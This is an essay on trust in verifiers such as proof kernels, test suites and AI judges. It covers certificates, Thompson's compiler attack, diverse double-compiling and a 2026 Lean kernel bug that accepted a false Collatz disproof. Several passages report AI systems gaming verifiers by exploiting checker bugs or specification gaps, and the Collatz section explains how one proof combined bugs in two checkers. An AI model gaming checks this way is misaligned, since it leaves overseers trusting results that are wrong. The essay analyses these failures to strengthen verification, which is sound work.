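# Who Checks the Checker? Trust in Proof Kernels, Test Suites and AI Fact-Checkers

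## Verifiers, specifications and the regress of trust

A verifier is a tool or procedure that accepts or rejects an answer from someone or something else. Programmers and mathematicians built verifiers to catch human mistakes, and people now also use them to check the output of AI systems. In mathematics, people write proofs in programs called proof assistants, such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle, which check each step. Test suites check code by running a program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. To check a factual claim, someone can search for sources. Where nothing more exact is available, a second AI model can judge the first model's answer.

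People turn to a verifier when they cannot judge an answer themselves. They must then trust the verifier, which may have bugs, may check something other than what they had in mind, or may accept an answer only because an AI has fitted it to the verifier's flaws. Checking the verifier means trusting whatever checks it, and philosophers have argued since antiquity about where such a regress can end.

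### Finding an answer and checking one

Suppose someone asks an AI whether 8051 is prime, meaning divisible only by 1 and itself. The AI answers that 8051 is composite (not prime) because it equals 83 × 97. Anyone can check this by doing the multiplication, and the check works whether the AI reasoned its way to the factors or guessed them.

The same person then asks about 8053, and the AI answers that it is prime. The answer is right, but no single multiplication can prove it. A composite number always has a prime factor no larger than its square root, which here is just under 90, so checking by hand means dividing 8053 by each of the 24 primes from 2 to 89 and finding a remainder every time. One example of a factor is enough to prove that 8051 is composite, but proving that 8053 is prime means ruling out all possible factors. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, makes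 the same distinction for software: a bug report identifies one failure that a person can inspect, while a proof of correctness covers every case, and a mistake in any of the definitions behind it can invalidate it.

Claims about all cases become much easier to check when they come with a certificate, which is extra evidence supplied for that purpose. The factors 83 and 97 certify that 8051 is not prime. In 1975 the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt devised a less obvious kind of certificate for primes. To certify 8053, the AI would supply the number 2 and the prime factors of 8052, which are 2, 2, 3, 11 and 61. A checking program raises 2 to the power 8052 and divides by 8053; the remainder must be 1. It then repeats the calculation with the exponent divided by 2, by 3, by 11 and by 61, and none of those remainders may be 1 (they are 8052, 3497, 2180 and 6694). A theorem of Édouard Lucas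 guarantees that a number which passes is prime, provided that the supplied factors are themselves prime. The check stays fast for numbers with hundreds of digits, but finding the certificate may be slow because someone has to factorise the number one below the prime.

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) turns this into a general design rule. A program that receives an input x should return its output y with a witness w (the paper's other word for a certificate), and a separate checker should accept only if w proves that y is the right output for x. The user can then be sure of this output without trusting the program that found it, or even understanding how it works. The paper also requires that the user be able to see *why* the witness proves the answer. The factors of 8051 meet that condition for anyone who can multiply, but Pratt's certificate meets it only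 for people who know Lucas's theorem, and everyone else takes the theorem on trust.

Tasks differ greatly in how much easier it is to check an answer than to find one. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A finished sudoku takes moments to check, the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to compute, and a new diet takes one sentence to propose but years to test. Wei also notes that preparation can make checking easier, since an answer key makes competition mathematics trivial to mark and a good set of tests spares people from reading code line by line. Cook (2024) concludes in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that an AI's unreliability does not matter much where checking is far easier than generating. That is true as long as the check itself is right, which in the case of an answer key depends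 on whoever wrote it.

### From the question to the report

Four links connect what a person wants to know with what they end up believing: the question, the specification, the verdict and the report. Each can fail while the others hold. Suppose an organiser wants to set out 8051 chairs in a rectangular block and asks an AI for a layout. A small program checks the AI's answer, and a web page displays the result.

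| Link | In the example | One way for it to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Question: what the person wants to know | How can 8051 chairs stand in equal rows? | The organiser has miscounted. There are 8053 chairs, and 8053 is prime, so no such block exists. |
| Specification: the exact statement that the verifier checks an answer against | Rows × chairs per row = 8051 | A single row of 8051 chairs satisfies it. The organiser wanted several rows but never wrote that down. |
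| Verdict: what the verifier decides | The program multiplies and compares. | The program compares only the last two digits, so it accepts 3 rows of 17, which make 51. |
| Report: what reaches the person | The page shows a tick or a cross. | The page shows a tick whenever the program finishes without crashing, whatever the verdict. |

The single row of 8051 chairs exposes a specification gap, a difference between what people wanted checked and what the specification states. The 3 rows of 17 are a false acceptance, in which the verifier accepts a wrong answer. For the organiser, the single row is also a false acceptance, although the program made no mistake. The opposite error is a false rejection, in which the verifier rejects a right answer, as a program would if it ran out of time on 83 × 97 and returned "no".

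False rejections usually do less harm than false acceptances. McConnell and colleagues point out that when a checker rejects a witness, the output may still be correct, but the user discards it anyway. The user can then ask for another answer, or for the same one with better evidence, whereas a false acceptance gives no sign that anything is wrong. *Trusting the Verifier*, from TPTP, a project that maintains test problems for theorem-proving programs, also treats catching every fault as more important than never raising a false alarm.

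A verifier's trusted base is everything that must work correctly for its acceptances to be reliable. For the chairs, it contains the checking program, the software and hardware that run it, and the web page. A verifier is useful because the AI is outside this base. However unreliable the AI is, an acceptance can be trusted if everything in the base works. Some projects now list what they trust. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes a "farm" of AI agents that write software along with proofs of its correctness. No human reviews the code or the proofs, but a human reviews each specification to check that it states what people meant. The project tests unproved code, such as the parsers that read input files, in other ways and lists it in a "trust manifest". Keles wants every claim of formal verification to come with such a list, and wants people to stop calling software "formally verified"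 without naming the properties that have been proved.

### Bugs, wrong questions and gaming

A buggy verifier wrongly judges whether its specification has been met. Suppose a program that checks Pratt's primality certificates fails to test whether the supplied factors are prime. Someone submits the number 85 with the base 4 and the "factors" 6 and 14, whose product is 84. The program raises 4 to the power 84, divides by 85 and gets the remainder 1, as required. It then does the same with the powers 84/6 and 84/14 and gets the remainder 16 both times, which also passes because only a remainder of 1 would fail. So it accepts 85 as prime, although 85 is 5 × 17. Mature tools have such faults too. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) records the repair of a bug that let a malicious program get Lean to accept a proof of any statement.

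A verifier with no bugs can still check a proof of the wrong statement. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference, Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, but not that the statement is the intended one. Even careful people can formalize the wrong statement. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, take an example from Flyspeck, the project that produced a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack equal spheres. The result bounds the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r. The intended claim is that one constant c works for every packing, but in the version that Flyspeck's leader Thomas Hales established, c may depend on the packing. The two claims differ only in the order of "for every packing" and "there is a constant", and checking the proof steps could not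 have revealed the difference.

Gaming a verifier means getting it to accept an answer by exploiting its faults rather than by being right. A person who submits 6 and 14 by accident has found a bug that might otherwise go unnoticed for years. An AI that submits them because such answers pass makes a rare error routine. Even without a bug, an AI can exploit a gap in the specification. For example, if it has trouble finding factors, it can always propose a single row of chairs.

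This can happen without the AI intending to deceive anyone. Developers often train AI systems by rewarding answers that a verifier accepts, and a wrongly accepted answer earns the same reward as a correct one. Wei proposes as a "verifier's law" that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), similarly argues that an AI can practise a task if it is verifiable. Strictly, the AI is practising getting past the verifier. In *'Trust but verify'; or, 'the correctness ratchet'*, the programmer Niko Matsakis (2026) reports from working with AI coding agents that they pursue a target very persistently and readily take shortcuts that nobody intended.

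It is less clear how often this happens with proofs. On a forum for Lean users, Rute (2025) described AI systems exploiting quirks of Lean to produce proofs that look believable but are not, sometimes just by placing contradictory assumptions before the theorem. Rute called such cases rare so far. Lean's manual distinguishes "honest" proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from "malicious" ones, which call for stricter checks, and it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

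Different failures need different remedies. A second, independently written checking program will probably catch a bug in the first. It will not help if the specification states the wrong question, because both programs check against the same specification. Someone who understands the intended question has to read the specification to find that error. A verifier's good record over years of human work is little evidence of how it will perform against a system that tries thousands of answers and keeps whatever passes.

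### Agrippa's trilemma

Suppose the person with the number 8053 asks why they should believe the checking program. The answer might be that a colleague has reviewed it or that another program agrees with it. They can then ask why they should believe the colleague or the other program. This is the regress of trust. Trusting a verifier needs a reason, and that reason may be another verifier, which needs a reason to be trusted too.

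The argument goes back at least to Sextus Empiricus, a sceptic who probably lived in the second or third century CE, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014). In *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, he sets out five "modes", or patterns of argument, for bringing people to suspend judgement. Tradition credits them to an earlier sceptic, Agrippa, and three of them together make up Agrippa's trilemma. If we ask someone for the reason behind a belief, and then for the reason behind each further reason, the reasons may go on for ever, in which case "we possess no starting-point for our argument". They may run in a circle, so that the disputed belief is among the reasons given for it. Or the person may stop at an assumption, and then, Sextus says, an opponent may assume the opposite with just as much right.

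All three outcomes have counterparts among verifiers. Nobody can build a checker for every checker. Circles are easy to build, since an AI can review the program that will judge its own answers, or several verifiers can check one another. The weakness of mutual checking, TPTP notes, is that either all the systems are right or all of them are wrong. The remaining option is to stop at some checker and trust it. Nash remarked that "there has to be trust somewhere" in a Lean forum discussion of how dishonest code could make Lean present a false theorem as properly proved (Buzzard, Nash and Wieser, 2023).

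The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism* sorts philosophers' responses to this regress by the premise each rejects. Infinitists hold that an endless chain of reasons can justify a belief if a further reason is always available. Coherentists hold that beliefs can support one another as a system. The usual objection is that a system can be coherent and still be false, just as two programs with the same bug can agree on a wrong answer. Foundationalists hold that some beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs, and many of them appeal to experience. On one version, an experience justifies a belief if the experience is reliably connected with the truth, even if the believer can't show that it is.

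The appeal to reliability comes closest to how engineers treat their tools. TPTP names empirical testing as the only way out of the "cycle of doubt", and advises people to base their trust on a weak system that approves only small steps. Critics of the reliability view object that believers cannot tell from the inside whether their beliefs are reliably connected to the truth. A track record partly answers this objection, but only for inputs like those already tried.

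Checking specifications also leads to a regress. Kallel and El Louadi ask how a machine could check that a formal statement faithfully renders an informal question. The machine would need a formal version of the question for comparison, and someone would then have to ask whether that version is faithful. They conclude that the chain always ends in an unaided human judgement, which no tool could remove even in principle. They credit the underlying point to the philosopher James Fetzer, who argued in 1988 that a proof relates formal objects only to one another, not to the things they represent. The argument establishes that some judgement remains, but not that it must stay as hard as it was. A machine can prove that two specifications written by different people are equivalent, or list the strange cases that a specification allows. An organiser who sees "one row of 8051 chairs" on such a list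 will know to rule it out.

The trilemma doesn't help anyone decide whether to trust an AI or a tool, because it counts equally against the AI's word, the tool's verdict and the person's own multiplication. Anyone who has to act will stop checking somewhere, so the practical question is whether the AI or the tool is the better place to stop. For 8051, the person can multiply and needs neither. For 8053, a short program that rests on a theorem read by generations of mathematicians deserves more trust than an AI's word, even if the AI is usually right about primes. With a long proof, the comparison depends on the proof assistant's kernel, the small part of it that makes the final decision, and on whether anyone competent has read the statement. With an essay full of factual claims, the tool may be another AI that learned from much the same text and tends to make the same mistakes, so its approval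 may add very little to the first AI's word.

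## Thompson's compiler and the argument that checking never ends

A proof assistant's kernel is a program, and like most programs it is written as source code, which a compiler translates into an executable, the file of machine instructions that the computer runs. Someone who reads every line of the kernel's source code and finds no fault is still trusting the compiler. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed how badly that trust can be misplaced. He gave a lecture on the subject in October 1983 (Cox, 2023, *Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler*) and published it in 1984 as *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

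### A Trojan horse that leaves no trace in the source

Thompson's example was a compiler for the programming language C that was itself written in C. Programmers make a new version of such a compiler by running the old executable on the new source code, so the new executable can inherit behavior that appears nowhere in that source.

Thompson began with a harmless example of a compiler passing on information that is no longer in its source code. C programmers write `\v` for the vertical tab character, whose code number is 11. Before the compiler supported `\v`, someone had to put the number 11 into its source code and build a new executable. They could then replace the 11 in the source with `\v`, because the new executable would translate `\v` into 11. Every later compiler gets the number from the executable that compiled it.

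A malicious change can survive in the same way. Thompson altered the compiler so that, whenever it compiled Unix's login program, it added code to accept a password that Thompson knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this, so Thompson added a second change that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled its own source. This requires a program that can reproduce its own text. After building one executable from the altered source, Thompson could delete both changes from the source. When the altered executable compiles the clean source, it produces another altered executable. The login program still accepts Thompson's password, and the source code of both programs shows no sign of the changes.

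Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from untrusted code. The same trick would work in other programs that handle programs, or in a processor's microcode, and the lower the level, the harder it would be to find.

Thompson also tried the attack on a real victim. Schneier, in *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, writes that the victim never noticed, even when examining the executable with a disassembler, because the compiler had sabotaged the disassembler as well. The security researcher David A. Wheeler gives a different account in *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, based on what Thompson recalled in 2021. A bug made the compiler grow by one byte at every rebuild. The users noticed the growth and tinkered with the compiler until the self-copying broke, but Thompson was never sure whether they had realised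 what was happening. A cruder attack spread much further in 2015, when attackers persuaded app developers to use a doctored copy of Xcode, Apple's programming tool. The security firm FireEye estimated that malicious code got into more than 4,000 apps.

### Checking one compiler with another

For two decades, people in computer security assumed that Thompson's attack had no defence. In his dissertation, Wheeler (2009) developed one from a few sentences by Henry Spencer and called it diverse double-compiling. The method uses the suspect compiler's executable (A), the source code it supposedly came from (S), and a second compiler of different origin (T).

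1. Compile S with T. Call the resulting executable X.
2. Compile S again, this time with X. Call the result Y.
3. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

X and A will normally differ, because T and A translate source code into different instructions. But if A is clean, X and A are translations of the same source, so they must produce the same output from the same input. Running A on S gives A back, which anyone can test beforehand, so Y, the result of running X on S, must also match A. If A contains Thompson's Trojan horse and T does not, X and Y are clean and Y will not match A. Testing A only against itself would miss this, since a well-made Trojan horse reproduces itself exactly. These steps apply to a compiler that compiles itself. If a different "parent" compiler built A, the first step uses the parent's source code instead of S.

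The method requires a deterministic parent compiler, one that always gives the same output for the same input, and T must be able to compile the source code. T, the comparison program and the computer must not contain anything that interferes with the test. T can be slow and full of bugs, and Wheeler points out that it could even contain malicious code, as long as neither the bugs nor the malicious code affects the test. The defender can choose or write T after the attacker has finished, so an attacker would have to sabotage several compilers without knowing which ones the defender might use.

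A match shows that the executable corresponds to its source code, but the source may still contain malicious code or mistakes. In 2016 people discovered that a version of Microsoft's Visual Studio was quietly inserting calls that collected usage data into the programs it compiled, and Wheeler says that diverse double-compiling could not typically detect that sort of thing. A match does give people a good reason to read the source, because they know it describes the compiler they are running.

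Wheeler demonstrated the method on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and GCC, a large, widely used compiler. The developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler meant as a clean starting point for building a whole operating system, later applied it with three versions of GCC on three Linux-based systems and got identical files each time. Wheeler thinks this adds only limited confidence, since the three systems share many components and their compilers were versions of the same program. The test would have missed a fault common to all of them.

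In a mailing-list exchange about the dissertation, Evron (2009) objected that the chain of trust continues past the compiler until someone takes something on blind faith. Wheeler answered that "compiler" can be redefined to include other components. That helps with software, but two hardware chips cannot easily be compared bit by bit. Diverse double-compiling does not end the regress, but it replaces trust in one executable with the much more believable assumption that two compilers of separate origin do not hide the same Trojan horse.

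### Proof as a social process

Thompson's lecture was about sabotage. A few years earlier, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) had argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that formal checking could not give people confidence in programs even if everyone involved was honest. They wrote that mathematicians' belief in a theorem grows as it survives a social process. Someone explains the proof to colleagues and circulates a draft, referees read it, and other mathematicians put it in their own words, generalise it, use it in further proofs and connect it with other fields. A formal verification of a program, they argued, is so long and dull that nobody will do any of that with it, so people have to believe it "blindly, as a pure act of faith", or not at all.

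Because of the paper, funding for program verification fell and students were told to avoid the field, according to Computational Complexity (2021), a blog on theoretical computer science. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who replied at the time in a *Letter to the Editor*, later wrote that the paper made excellent observations but presented a false choice between ignoring verification and believing its most naive advocates. Lipton (2019) reports that his title, *a polemical overreach*, came from a critic who wanted the paper left out of a collection of classics.

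De Millo and colleagues also thought fully automatic verification was out of the question, and predicted that an automatic verifier run on any real program would never print "VERIFIED". Computers have far exceeded these expectations in mathematics. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took people about 20 work-years and ran to about 500,000 lines, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had translated from ordinary mathematics into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. But nobody is going to read 13 million lines, so the question about belief remains.

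### Thompson's argument applied to Lean

Two of the three returned to the subject in November 2026, after OpenAI had released 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts, some with Lean proofs. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) raise three objections, which they call pillars. One is that the formal definitions may not match what mathematicians meant, and another is that a proof nobody can read is useless. The remaining one, the "pillar of regress", applies Thompson's argument to Lean. They argue that anyone who accepts a Lean-checked proof from an AI must trust the AI's reasoning, its translation into Lean code, Lean's kernel, the compiler that built the kernel and the operating system underneath. They call such a proof "nothing more than a dogmatic assertion wrapped in a compiler script" unless mathematicians can trace and check every link.

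As a series of premises, the argument is roughly this:

1. A verifier's verdict justifies belief only if people can trust the verifier.
2. That trust needs a reason.
3. Every verifier is fallible, including any that people use to check the first.
4. So machine checking settles nothing.

A verdict from an untrustworthy verifier is worth little, but DeMillo and Lipton list too many things that must be trusted. The AI's reasoning need not be trusted, because the kernel checks the finished proof however the AI found it. The translation into Lean matters for the theorem's statement and definitions, which people have to read anyway. If the translation garbles a proof step, the kernel should reject it. The remaining things to trust are the kernel and the software and hardware it runs on.

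DeMillo and Lipton also treat OpenAI's withdrawal of some manuscripts as a sign that the whole process is fragile. But according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), none of the three papers that OpenAI retracted over a sign error came with Lean code. Three papers are a small sample, and without Lean code they are poor evidence against checking proofs in Lean.

Trust in the kernel needs a reason, as the second premise says, but that reason doesn't have to come from something more trustworthy than the kernel. In diverse double-compiling, neither compiler has to be above suspicion, and their agreement is informative because the same sabotage is unlikely to be in both. People can also read a small kernel, try to break it, or run the same proof through a checker that someone else wrote. Some checkers come with a proof of their own correctness, though something has to check that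 proof too. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, says that programmers' assumptions about hardware, operating systems and compilers each need addressing somehow, though not necessarily by formal verification.

Thompson's attack would also be hard to carry out on Lean. Someone would have to plant code in a compiler to recognise Lean's kernel and make it accept chosen false proofs, and do the same for every other checker people might use for comparison. This is possible, but an AI that only writes proofs does not write or change the compiler. Ordinary bugs are a more pressing worry. In July 2026, one let an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture through Lean's kernel, according to the developers' account quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

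So the third premise is true, and DeMillo and Lipton give a reason to take it seriously. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so one false theorem in a shared library could let people "prove" whatever they like. They call this a "Single Point of Collapse". Lean's main library, mathlib, now holds nearly 300,000 theorems, and AI systems are producing formal mathematics faster than anyone can read it. The danger is real when an AI is searching for any proof that passes, because one flaw in the kernel is enough to prove every false claim. But a flaw does not invalidate proofs that never use it. Once the developers have fixed the kernel, anyone can recheck the old proofs and see which ones fail.

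### From "fallible" to "settles nothing"

The argument fails at its conclusion. If "settles" means "puts beyond all possible doubt", machine checking settles nothing, but neither does anything else people do. In this sense, DeMillo and Lipton have a fair target in the claim they quote from Lean's home page, that its kernel "guarantees absolute correctness". If "settles" means "gives people good enough reason to believe", the conclusion needs a further premise, that only an infallible check can give a good reason. De Millo and colleagues had themselves rejected that premise in 1979, when they wrote that engineers build reliable bridges and aircraft, and that "reliable" never means "perfect".

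A fallible checker can still filter out most wrong proofs. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 proofs, of which 600 are right, and a checker accepts all 600 along with 4 of the 400 wrong ones, or 1 per cent. Of the 604 accepted proofs, 99.3 per cent are right, compared with 60 per cent before checking. Now suppose the AI has learned to exploit the checker's faults, so that half of its wrong proofs pass. Then 600 of the 800 accepted proofs are right, or 75 per cent.

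In general, if a share *p* of the proofs is right, and the checker accepts all of those and a share *f* of the wrong ones, the share of accepted proofs that are right is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

This falls to *p*, the reliability of the author alone, only if *f* is 1 and the checker accepts every wrong proof. Anyone who says that a checked proof deserves no more trust than its author is therefore claiming that the checker can't tell right proofs from wrong ones at all, and the fact that it sometimes errs is far from enough to show that.

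Critics can fairly reply that nobody knows *f* for an AI that searches for holes. For someone who wants to know whether a theorem is true, *f* should also include valid proofs of the wrong statement. On these grounds, Xena takes the middle position that Lean code carries an important signal, but that people need to run some tests first when an AI has written it. It rejects both the view that Lean-checked papers are definitely correct and the view that Lean's bugs make its verdicts nearly worthless.

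DeMillo and Lipton end up closer to this than their regress argument suggests. In their conclusion, they list Lean verification among several things that offer "different grounds for rational inference", and they object to granting any of them authority because of where it came from. That rule is sensible, but it is incompatible with calling a checked proof a mere dogmatic assertion.

### Referees face the same regress

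If the regress argument worked, it would also work against human referees, since they are fallible too. De Millo and colleagues recall that Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the fatal flaw. Avigad recounts in *The Mechanization of Mathematics* that refereeing also led Thomas Hales to start Flyspeck, the project to check the Kepler proof by computer.

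De Millo and colleagues would answer that mathematicians correct one another in the long run. In one of their examples, an American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same topological object. They exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. Then a third group produced another proof that agreed with the Americans, and the Japanese group withdrew to reconsider. Nobody had found the error, but people shifted their belief because independent attempts agreed, which is also how diverse double-compiling works.

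The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of the primes, now allows a direct comparison between checking by machine and checking by people. Levent Alpöge's proof, made with the AI model Claude, is a Lean archive of 17 million lines. Alessandro Masullo, a mathematician at Stanford, had earlier written a 940-page proof without AI. According to Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a post on DeMillo's blog, the number theorist Brian Conrad has been reviewing Masullo's proof for months and says it is still under major revision. The post presents this as the pace of real peer review. Conrad's review will surely provide things that a Lean check cannot, such as an explanation of why the method works or where it breaks. But very few people can understand those 940 pages, so if the reviewers approve the proof, nearly everyone else will believe it because they trust the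 reviewers.

Human referees and proof kernels fail in different ways. A referee gets tired, skips a step that looks routine, or gives a famous author the benefit of the doubt. A kernel does none of this, but every copy of the same version has the same bugs, so rerunning it can repeat a mistake. Unlike a kernel, a referee can also notice that a definition is pointless or that a theorem is not the one people cared about. This is a good reason to use both where possible. DeMillo and Lipton are right to stress that human attention is scarce, but that scarcity also means careful reading cannot be the only check on AI-written mathematics.

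### Belief on authority

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, accepts more of Lean's verdicts than DeMillo and Lipton do but is still dissatisfied. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he says he believes claims that people have verified in Lean, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He takes his standard from Descartes, who resolved to accept nothing unless he was entirely convinced of it. Mathematicians can meet this standard better than most people because their objects are abstract. For example, someone who doubts that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points can try to picture a third, and failing to do so convinces them. Lean automates the doubting, but the person who reads its verdict has not done it themselves. By this standard, Friedman does not know that OpenAI's results are true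 until he has studied them and convinced himself.

This is a stricter notion of knowledge than most people use, and it applies equally to a theorem that a mathematician cites from a journal without working through the proof. It is a good rule for learning mathematics but too strict for deciding what to believe. Friedman, who believes the Lean-checked claims anyway, does not use it for that purpose.

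sunshowers (2026), in *When science communicators spread misinformation*, sees the same separation as Lean's whole purpose. Mathematicians used to establish that a statement was valid by coming to understand it, and a formal system lets people have the first without the second, provided that its theory is sound and that they can also rely on the program that implements it. The post was a response to a science communicator's joke about an AI proof so long that "you cannot check it". People can check it by running a program, although most of them will not understand the proof any better afterwards.

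Someone who cannot follow a proof has to rely on an authority, such as the AI, a referee or a proof checker. Some authorities are easier for an outsider to test than others. A referee's private judgement is hard to repeat, but anyone with a large enough computer can rerun a Lean proof or give it to a checker by a different author. If the two checkers disagreed, that would be public evidence that one of them is wrong.

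## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted

In July 2026, two Lean checkers by different authors accepted a false proof that claimed to refute the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has found a starting number that doesn't reach 1. The false proof passed because of a bug in Lean's kernel, the one part of Lean that its users have to trust.

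### What a kernel is for

People usually write Lean proofs by calling tactics, programs that search for the logical steps, or by letting an AI write everything. Tactics are complicated and may have bugs, and an AI may try anything. Lean therefore turns each finished proof into a proof term, a complete record of the argument in Lean's basic logical language, and passes it to the kernel, the only part of Lean that can admit a theorem. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checkers, describes the kernel as an implementation of Lean's logic with as little machinery as possible.

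The idea comes from LCF, a proof assistant that Robin Milner developed in the 1970s. He designed a programming language for it, ML, in which a programmer can declare an abstract type and specify the only functions that can create values of that type. In LCF, "theorem" is an abstract type, and those functions are the rules of inference. One of them takes the theorems "if A, then B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". A tactic can call these functions in any order. A badly written tactic may fail or run forever, but it cannot produce a theorem that the rules do not allow.

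LCF doesn't need to store proofs, because only its rules can produce a theorem. Lean stores them as proof terms, which other programs can check as a second safeguard. A proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion, named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, if it can write out complete proofs for a simple, separate program to check. Two such programs for Lean are nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and lean4lean, which Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean itself. In March 2026 Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, defended proof terms as certificates that anyone can check independently.

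Relying on one small kernel also concentrates the risk. Lean has a proposition called False, which by definition has no proof. Any statement follows from a proof of False, because deriving it only requires checking each way that proof could have been built, and there are none. If the kernel ever accepts a proof of False, one more line is enough to prove either the Collatz conjecture or its negation. People who look for soundness bugs, the faults that let a checker accept false theorems, therefore usually try to prove False itself.

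### Three days in July

According to De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Ramana Kumar published the AI-assisted "disproof" on 25 July. It contained no `sorry`, the word Lean users write in place of a missing step. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the bug. The developers had a fix within an hour and released a corrected version of Lean the same day. VulnCheck's advisory, *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*, lists every earlier version of Lean 4 as affected and rates the problem as medium (6.8 out of 10).

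The disproof seems to have fooled nobody for long. A security researcher who later bet money on the next such case says that Kumar had found the bug and used it to publicise a new company. The company relies on Candle, a proof checker that has itself been proved correct and which Kumar co-authored. According to the same researcher, anyone who reviewed the disproof could see that it was a cheat, and so could the AI model Claude.

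Joachim Breitner works at the Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), he reports that as of December 2026 he had not seen any AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had asked it to, only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. So the Collatz case is evidence that a person with an AI model could get a false theorem past two checkers, but not that AI systems do this of their own accord. Developers who reward an AI for every accepted proof would, however, give it an incentive to.

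### The missing check

The bug was in the kernel's treatment of nested inductive types. An inductive type is a type defined by listing the ways to build its members. A natural number, for instance, is either 0 or the successor of another natural number. A definition is nested if the new type appears inside another type, as in "a tree is a node with a list of trees". For this example, the kernel makes an auxiliary type, a copy of the definition of lists with "tree" filled in. It then defines trees and lists of trees together.

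Some types take a parameter that their members never use, which programmers call a phantom parameter. For example, a "labelled list" could take a type of item and a label, but have rules for building lists that mention only the items. If someone defines trees using labelled lists of trees, the kernel's auxiliary copy omits the label. The kernel checked the copy but not the label, so someone could put an expression there that broke Lean's typing rules and use it to prove False. The repaired kernel also checks the arguments given for phantom parameters.

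An ordinary user would not have run into the bug, because Lean's front end, which translates source code into terms, checks the label and rejects a bad one. Kumar's proof bypassed the front end by using metaprogramming, code that runs while Lean processes a file, to send the faulty definition straight to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming. De Moura calls the idea misguided, since an attacker could also write Lean's compiled files directly or change the computer's memory. The front end is untrusted by design. If the kernel depended on it to reject bad terms, the front end would have to be trusted too, and there would be little point in keeping the kernel small.

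De Moura also insists that this was a mistake in the program, not a flaw in Lean's theory. The theory has good mathematical support. Lean's logic is a version of a system called the calculus of inductive constructions. In the October 2026 guest post on Terence Tao's blog, Hales discusses Lean's reliability and cites a 1997 paper in which Benjamin Werner translated ordinary set theory into that system. Werner also translated a version of the system back into set theory, with extra axioms stating that certain enormous infinite sets, the inaccessible cardinals, exist.

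Two weeks later, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) published a sharper result in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*. They proved that Lean's type theory can prove a statement about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers exactly when set theory with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals can. The Collatz conjecture is such a statement, so if Lean's theory refuted it, that set theory would refute it too, and a proof of False would mean that the set theory was contradictory. Most mathematicians would sooner suspect a bug in the program, which was the cause in July. But the theorem is only about the type theory, so users still rely on the kernel to implement that theory correctly.

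### Why the second checker agreed

Nanoda checked the spot that Lean's kernel skipped, but it accepted the proof because of a different bug. A projection is an expression that takes one component out of a structure, such as the first member of a pair, and it includes the name of the structure's type. Older versions of nanoda did not verify that name. Jeremy Chen had reported this bug, and nanoda had a fix a week before anyone reported the Lean bug, but the disproof passed a copy from before the fix. The disproof's author had put an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted into the spot that Lean's kernel skipped.

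DeMillo and Lipton cite this as a failure of independent checking, writing that checkers like nanoda missed the error because of "shared architectural blind spots". But according to the release notes in *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), nanoda "does not suffer from the same bug", and de Moura's account of the two faults supports this. DeMillo and Lipton also call nanoda's failure "coincidental", which is hard to reconcile with a shared cause.

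Their description does fit lean4lean. Carneiro announced that checker on the Lean forum (*Lean4Lean*, 2023) as a "direct port" of the official kernel's C++ code, so it had the same gap in its handling of nested types. Having a different author and programming language did not help, because Carneiro had copied the design that contained the mistake. Carneiro and others are also trying to prove lean4lean correct, and *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that the work had already exposed one soundness bug. The proof had not reached inductive types by July 2026, but De Moura expects that it would have revealed the Collatz bug once it did.

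The nanoda case is also worrying because an attacker can deliberately exploit both checkers' bugs in one proof. Two unrelated bugs will almost never affect the same honest proof, but Lean's bug made them easy to combine. Its kernel ignored the phantom argument, so an attacker could put anything there, including whatever would trigger nanoda's bug. For that argument, using both checkers was no safer than using nanoda alone. Lean's developers acknowledge the problem in the release notes and tell anyone who may receive malicious proofs to update both programs.

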